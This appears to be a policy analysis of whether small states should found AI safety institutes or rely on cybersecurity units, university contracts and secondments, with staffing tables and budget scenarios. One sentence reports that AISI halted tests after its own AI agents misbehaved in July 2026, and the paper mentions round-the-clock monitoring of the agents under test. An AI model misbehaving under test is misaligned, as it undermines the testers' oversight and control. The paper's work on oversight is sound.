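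Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running models in any of the exercises, yet its Farsi analysis was among the most original results. A small state could contribute in the same way with a few language specialists and no computing of its own.

The drawback is that somebody else then chooses the models and controls the tests. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya has the right to run them again. Adan and colleagues couldn't tell from the reports whether Canada and Kenya had chosen their limited roles. An Estonian team joining a future exercise should ask for its own copy of the tests and permission to keep using them.

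### Whether a university or contractor could do the same

Universities and other researchers already do similar work. Masakhane, an African research community, led the translation of three benchmarks into 17 languages for IrokoBench, and its AfroBench covers 64 African languages. The network itself relied heavily on outside researchers, since all its tasks on fraud and data leaks came from public benchmarks except Kenya's ten.

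Australia took part in the 2025 exercises before it had its own institute. For the February exercise it used researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The researchers ran their own tests in Mandarin, which Canada's institute did not do for its languages. A government can therefore join this kind of work through an existing research body.

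Supporters of institutes reply that developers give a government body better access and take its findings more seriously. The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet support this, since Anthropic gave the American and British institutes access to the model before its release. The network's exercises offer no such support, because their testers used models that anyone could download or pay to use, and being part of a government gave them no obvious advantage. Small states' institutes may get more attention from developers than universities do, but there is little public evidence of this so far.

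A better argument for a government body is that it could keep testing over time. IrokoBench depended on five short-term sources of money and computing, and Adan and colleagues point out that none of the African projects they studied had permanent testing facilities. A one-off study of how models perform in Estonian would soon be out of date, because developers keep releasing new models.

But a government can also pay for continuity through a long contract, and the language work isn't expensive. If Estonia put the 700 prompts to two models and a native speaker spent five minutes on each answer, the judging would take about 117 hours, or three weeks for one person. A second person should judge a sample of the answers, since even careful judges disagree. The University of Tartu could do this after every major release for far less than an institute would cost.

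The contract should also guarantee the university's right to publish its results. Researchers who depend on one ministry for funding might otherwise be too lenient when evaluating the chatbot that the ministry has just bought.

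## Which tasks justify a national institute

An AI safety institute can do at least seven jobs, but a small state needs an institute for few of them. Only testing frontier models before release clearly calls for a separate organisation, and developers are unlikely to let a small state do that testing. A few people in the cybersecurity agency can test how AI affects the power grid and advise ministers in confidence. A university can test models in the national language, and existing bodies can handle standards, research grants and international meetings.

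A state of 5.5 million people with €5 million a year should therefore spend the money on small units, contracts and secondments. An institute starts to make sense at €50 million a year, especially for states outside the EU.

### Seven tasks and four questions

The Dutch cabinet wants to decide which technology the Netherlands and Europe must have themselves and where working with reliable partners is enough, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026). It doesn't aim for complete independence in AI.

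The table compares the tasks on four questions. E marks an answer that rests on evidence, such as a law, an official decision or a documented case, and J marks a judgement. All the team sizes are judgements, estimated from the work involved.

| Task | Who already does it | Does it need something only the state has? | Smallest good team | Would a lesser vehicle do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models before release | AISI, American government bodies and private evaluators (E) | Only for tests that use secret intelligence (J) | 15 for one risk (J) | No, except a share in a joint body (J) |
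| Testing AI in critical infrastructure | Some regulators and cybersecurity agencies (E) | Yes, details of the networks' weak points (J) | 5, with help from operators (J) | Yes, a unit in the cybersecurity agency (J) |
| Testing in the national language and under national law | Few bodies for small languages; the network's 2025 safeguard tests covered only two of the EU's (E) | No (J) | 2, plus paid native speakers and a lawyer (J) | Yes, a university contract (E) |
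| Confidential advice to ministers | Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, often without AI testers (J) | Yes, secret intelligence (E) | 6 (J) | Yes, a unit in the cybersecurity agency (J) |
| Work on standards | ISO, the IEC and European standards bodies (E) | No, national standards bodies can take part (E) | 1 or 2 (J) | Yes, a grant to the national standards body (J) |
| Funding safety research | Several governments, including Singapore's (E) | No, though only the state may pay for local subjects (J) | 2 (J) | Yes, the existing research council (J) |
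| Representing the state in the international network | Ten members, with the AI Office acting for the EU (E) | Yes, authority to speak for the government (E) | 2 (J) | Probably, since Australia took part before it had an institute (E) |

### Frontier models before release

A team that tested only whether new models can attack computer networks would need about 15 people. Five would build and run the tests, and another five would take turns monitoring the AI agents being tested, day and night. Three would look after the secure computers, and two would lead the team and deal with developers. Testing for each further risk would take perhaps five more specialists, since all the tests could share the same computers and monitoring staff.

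The existing testers are also growing. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, nearly twice its current annual budget, according to TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*. It also announced a new laboratory to track threats ranging from cyberattacks to biological risks. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the laboratory £200 million in credits for using their models, on terms not yet published. A team of 15 in Tallinn or Bern would ask the same companies for access with much less to offer them.

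None of the cheaper options gives a state what a national institute would. A secondee to AISI learns to run the tests but may not be free to send the results home, and a university grant doesn't provide access to an unreleased model. The closest substitutes are a share in a joint institute or, for EU members, access to ENISA's findings.

Small states would also have to compete for AISI's attention. After AISI tested Claude Mythos in April 2026, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners.

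### Critical infrastructure and the Swedish example

A government may want to know whether an attacker could use a model to break into the power grid, or whether the AI software that helps run the grid is reliable. Testing either requires details of the grid that its operator would share with its own government but probably not with a foreign institute.

Sweden gave the work on cyberattacks to existing organisations. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, announced a project with the Army Staff, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Näringsvärnet, a business group concerned with national defence. According to AI Sweden's *New initiative to strengthen Swedish cybersecurity* (2026), the partners want to find, test and strengthen the systems that are most vulnerable or matter most to society, and to see how quickly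 the country can bring the right people together. The day after announcing the project, they held a public online briefing for decision-makers.

In July the government formally tasked the NCSC, part of Sweden's signals intelligence agency FRA, with coordinating national work against AI-driven cyber threats and serving as the contact point for companies that make advanced models, according to the decision, *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (Regeringen, 2026). The centre also coordinates the Swedish position on AI and cybersecurity in European and international forums. The government asked for proposals by 13 November on how to continue, on condition that they fit within the agency's expected budget.

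A second decision followed on 3 September. With the armed forces' help, FRA is to start a pilot that uses AI tools to support essential services, according to Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt och Försvarsmakten att analysera och påbörja utvecklingen* (2026). The pilot might look for software weaknesses and test the defences of public bodies and companies. FRA's final report is due on 29 January 2027.

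Within five months of Mythos, Sweden had given an existing centre much of the infrastructure work and part of the advice and representation. This shows that a government can organise these tasks quickly without founding an institute, but not yet that the centre does them well.

One reason for doubt is that Sweden has told its agencies to work within their existing budgets, so they may have to neglect other work. Britain is putting £60 million into Cyber Shield, TVN24 reports, which would be about £9 million for a country of Sweden's size. Cyber Shield is a plan to use AI agents in national cyber defence, and the September decision names it as an example to learn from. The Swedish assignment also covers only cybersecurity, so the NCSC wouldn't be responsible for finding out whether a new model could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

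Checking AI software that helps run infrastructure is a different job, and sector regulators are well placed to do it. In the Netherlands, the cabinet wants the digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) and the transport inspectorate (ILT) to supervise such software, according to a letter to the lower house, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The RDI can already examine algorithms that keep telecoms networks stable and secure.

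This fits a distinction Araujo and colleagues drew in 2024. They thought sector agencies could best handle AI's effects on their own fields, but that governments would benefit from a dedicated body for advanced models because these change so fast. An inspector who knows how a telephone exchange fails can learn to test the AI in it, perhaps with a specialist from the cybersecurity agency in harder cases.

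### The national language and national law

Countries with a common language can share many AI safety tests, but not always those that depend on national law. Austria could use a German set of questions to see whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If the chatbot advises tenants, however, an answer that is correct under German law may be wrong under Austrian law, so the Austrian government would need its own lawyer to write the questions and mark the answers.

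None of this requires an institute. The joint tests showed that outside researchers can translate prompts and judge answers well. A ministry can also commission a study, as the Dutch interior ministry did when it asked the research organisation TNO to report on the use of open and European language models in government, according to Digital Government's *Exploration of open and European language models in government* (2026).

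Some countries have to collect language data before they can do much testing. Namibia, which has about three million people, opened a national AI institute in September 2026. One of its four centres will produce data sets because a national assessment found too little training data in the country's indigenous languages, according to iAfrica's *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*.

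The Namibian institute isn't an AI safety institute, but testers could use some of the same material. It is also meant to connect existing research bodies rather than compete with them. The government hasn't published the institute's budget or staff numbers, so other small states can't yet use it to estimate what such a centre costs.

### Confidential advice

Ministers can get good public advice without employing anyone. In Sweden, the Royal Academy of Engineering Sciences, IVA (2026), ran a working group on AI-driven cyber threats from May to June. Its members took part in a personal capacity and prepared their report in close contact with the NCSC and AI Sweden. In the Netherlands, the think tank Clingendael has assessed how AI might threaten the country's six official national security interests, including territorial and economic security.

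Such groups are cheap and can draw on people who would never join the civil service. But a minister can't show them secret intelligence, and they can't be expected to be on call at weekends. Some advisers may also have a commercial interest in the answer. *Sweden's support for cybersecurity in the age of generative AI* (Bridges and Bergh Johnsson, 2026) acknowledges help from Google Cloud, among other organisations. The paper is still worth considering, but Google makes frontier models, and a minister deciding whether to restrict one would also want advice from somebody else.

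A six-person unit inside the cybersecurity agency could provide that advice and keep one person on call at all times, with enough staff left to repeat published tests. At least one member should know biology or have a named contact in the public health agency, since a cybersecurity agency has little reason to employ biologists.

### Standards and research grants

The main international committee for AI standards is a joint body of ISO and the IEC. Fort explains that it responds to proposals from its members rather than setting its own agenda. A small state with one good expert can therefore make its own proposal.

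However, the committee usually revises a standard only every five years, and several generations of models may come out in that time. It therefore suits lasting subjects, such as how to define an incident or organise risk management. The international network's guidance is a better place to contribute on test methods that change every few months.

For an EU member, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC matter more than ISO. Standards are normally voluntary, but a law can refer to them, and CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards that will support the AI Act. If Finland has money for one standards expert, that person should probably spend more time on these standards than on ISO's.

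Fort argues that institutes can improve standards, which is a good reason for existing institutes to send their experts to standards meetings. It is a weak case for founding a new institute, because a country can get most of the same benefit by paying a university researcher to attend.

A state can manage research grants just as easily without an institute. Existing research councils know how to run competitions, and two officials with outside reviewers could distribute several million euros a year. The council's reviewers may prefer elegant research to useful work, so the unit that advises ministers should help write the research questions. For example, it could ask for a way to tell whether an AI agent has tampered with a water company's records, and let applicants choose the method.

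### The closest calls

Representation is the task that might justify a small institute even if it did little else. The network's members are mostly institutes, and a tester who has run the same experiments will follow their discussions better than a diplomat would. The AI Office also doesn't represent Norway or Switzerland there.

Still, Australia took part in the joint tests before it had an institute. Much diplomacy on AI also happens outside the network. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Netherlands had no institute when it published the statement. In its international AI strategy, the Dutch government (2026) plans to invest in its diplomats' knowledge of AI and build coalitions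 with like-minded countries.

A diplomat and a technical expert from the cybersecurity agency could represent most small states well enough. If the network refused to admit a country without an institute, the government could avoid the expense of founding one by giving the agency's unit a suitable name and a non-regulatory mandate.

Confidential advice to ministers is a close call between a new institute and a unit inside the existing cybersecurity agency. The agency may hesitate to tell a minister that its own defences have failed, or may treat every AI risk as a kind of hacking. An independent institute would have less reason to protect the agency's reputation but, as in the German plans, would start with less access to secret material. The unit is the better choice if its head may report directly to ministers, but not if every report has to pass through the agency's management.

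Whether infrastructure testing justifies a national institute depends on how many tests ministries need. A team of five could manage perhaps ten serious tests a year. If the health, energy and transport ministries together ask for 30, and most of the requests are sound, the team is too small. The government can then hire more people, give some of the work to sector regulators or found an institute. Until it has such a list of requests, it can only guess how large an institute it needs.

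A government can also choose the wrong existing body. In July 2026 Malaysia launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a state agency that coordinates the use of AI across government and serves as the national AI security institute, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. On the same day the government announced a separate Malaysian AI Safety Institute to test models and help develop standards.

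The two bodies' tasks seem to overlap, although the government may yet separate them. It is also awkward for an agency to judge the safety of AI while ministers measure its success by how much AI the country uses. A cybersecurity agency has its own bias, but it has no targets for increasing AI use.

### From a finding to a remedy

AISI could stop the tests itself when its own agents misbehaved in July 2026, but a tester usually finds a danger that only someone else can remove. Wählisch asks which authority could then demand a correction, when other agencies must be involved, and when the public should be told.

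Suppose a Dutch team finds that a widely used model can take control of a pumping station. The remedy depends on where the fault lies.

| Where the fault lies | Whom to tell first | Who can order a remedy in an EU state | Who can do so outside the EU and EEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pumping station's own network | The operator and the cybersecurity agency | The regulator responsible for the operator's cybersecurity | The same kind of regulator, if national law provides for one |
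| AI software that the operator bought | The operator, the supplier and the market surveillance authority | The market surveillance authority, once the relevant rules apply | A national product regulator, if it has the power |
| The general-purpose model itself | The developer, the cybersecurity agency and the AI Office | The Commission | Nobody, unless the state has passed its own law |

The operator can often act before anyone has settled who is at fault. It can disconnect the pump controls from the internet the same day, while the developer may need weeks to correct the model. The testers should therefore phone the operator first and write the full report afterwards.

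Delays in national law can leave gaps in enforcement. Dutch regulators, including the data protection authority for AI in schools, will receive their powers under the AI Act only when the law designating them takes effect. If a new institute found serious faults in exam-marking software before then, it could report them to the data protection authority, which could act only under the privacy laws it already enforces.

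A short written procedure would prevent much of the confusion. It should specify who receives each kind of warning, the deadline for a reply and who decides if two agencies disagree. The recipient may reject the testers' advice but should have to explain why. If nobody replies, the testers should be able to go directly to a minister.

The procedure also has to settle when to warn the public. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a fault before they publish it, which may now be too long in some cases. According to the Swedish government's July decision, AI leaves less time to fix weaknesses before attackers use them, and it is hard to keep up with the number of weaknesses found using existing procedures. But a warning that reveals a fault before a repair exists can help attackers. The testers could immediately publish simple protective steps, such as switching off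 remote access, and hold back the details of the fault.

### Measuring impact

An institute can easily count its reports and conferences, but these figures don't show whether anyone is safer. Wählisch would also ask whether the institute's work improved the defences of critical infrastructure or produced tools that others adopted. When the results are secret, he suggests publishing totals and anonymised case studies.

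These improvements are hard to attribute to the institute. A developer might have fixed a fault anyway, and nobody can observe an attack that didn't happen. A unit under pressure to show results may also report many trivial faults and skip difficult tests.

It helps to record every finding from the start, with the date, who was told, what they changed and whether somebody else had already reported the problem. Suppose a unit in the cybersecurity agency made 40 findings in a year, at a cost of €1.5 million. AISI had already published 25 of them, and nine of the other 15 led an operator or developer to fix something, so each new fix cost about €167,000. That is good value if one of the fixes kept a hospital's emergency department running, but poor value if all nine concerned a library's opening hours.

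The same record lets a government compare an institute with its alternatives. Sweden could try this in its pilot, because the government wants the pilot to bring practical benefits to the organisations it helps and to be suitable for expansion to many more. Six months after helping each hospital or power company, FRA could ask what it had changed. If most had changed nothing, Sweden would have little reason to expand the pilot, and even less to turn it into an institute.

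Advice needs a different test, because a minister who follows good advice may rightly do nothing. The unit could record its forecasts, such as whether criminals will be able to use a new model against the country's banks within a year, and later check how often they were right. It could also record how long ministers waited for an answer.

### Two states of 5.5 million people

The table compares two hypothetical states of 5.5 million people, one in the EU and the other outside both the EU and the EEA. Neither has an institute or its own seat in the international network. The table suggests, in millions of euros, how each might divide a budget of €5 million or €50 million a year among the seven tasks. At AISI's cost of about €300,000 per employee, the smaller budget would pay for 16 people and the larger for about 165.

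| Task | EU state, €5m | Outside state, €5m | EU state, €50m | Outside state, €50m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 0 | 0 | 15 | 18 |
| Critical infrastructure | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Language and law | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Confidential advice | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Standards | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Research grants | 0.7 | 0.3 | 15 | 9 |
| Representation, including secondments | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |

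With €5 million, neither state should found an institute. Both would assign five people to infrastructure and six to advice, all in the cybersecurity agency, and pay a university to do the language tests. The state outside the EU would spend more on secondees and agreements with foreign institutes, because it can't ask the AI Office for anything. The EU state could spend a little more on standards, since European standards will affect how it enforces the AI Act.

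With €50 million, the outside state should found an institute. Its work on frontier models, infrastructure, language and advice would cost €36 million and employ about 120 people, too many for a small cybersecurity agency to absorb easily. Sixty of them could test public and open-weight models for several risks. The state would still want information from AISI, but it could offer its own results in return.

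The choice is less clear for the EU state. The AI Office already has legal power over developers, and ENISA has tested models that a small national team might never get access to. The state would do better to put €15 million a year into a joint institute with its neighbours. If three other states did the same, the institute would have €60 million a year, roughly four fifths of AISI's budget. If no neighbour would join, a national institute would be a reasonable second choice.

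Neither state has to spend €50 million just because it can. That is about €9 per person, roughly eight times what Britain spends per person on AISI. Some of the money might do more good spent on updating hospital software.

These recommendations depend mostly on access to models. They assume that developers won't let a small state test their models before release but will keep selling it the public versions. If OpenAI or Anthropic offered either state reliable pre-release access, the advice for the €5 million budget would reverse, and the state should probably found a small, specialised institute. A team of 15 testing for one risk would cost €4.5 million. Its testers could also advise ministers, and other countries might share their own findings in return for its results.

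The advice on the outside state's €50 million would reverse if access to leading models got much worse. In June 2026, a ban cut foreign users off from two of these models for nearly three weeks. If such a ban became permanent and covered other developers, and open-weight models fell far behind, 60 testers would have little worth testing. The state should then keep the small unit and spend most of the money on protecting its networks.

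The recommendations also depend on the AI Office and AISI sometimes warning small states of a danger in time, which is doubtful. If they don't, a national institute could give early warning only if it had access to models before their release. Before asking parliament to fund an institute, a government should therefore ask the developers, and if necessary the US government, what access its testers would get.
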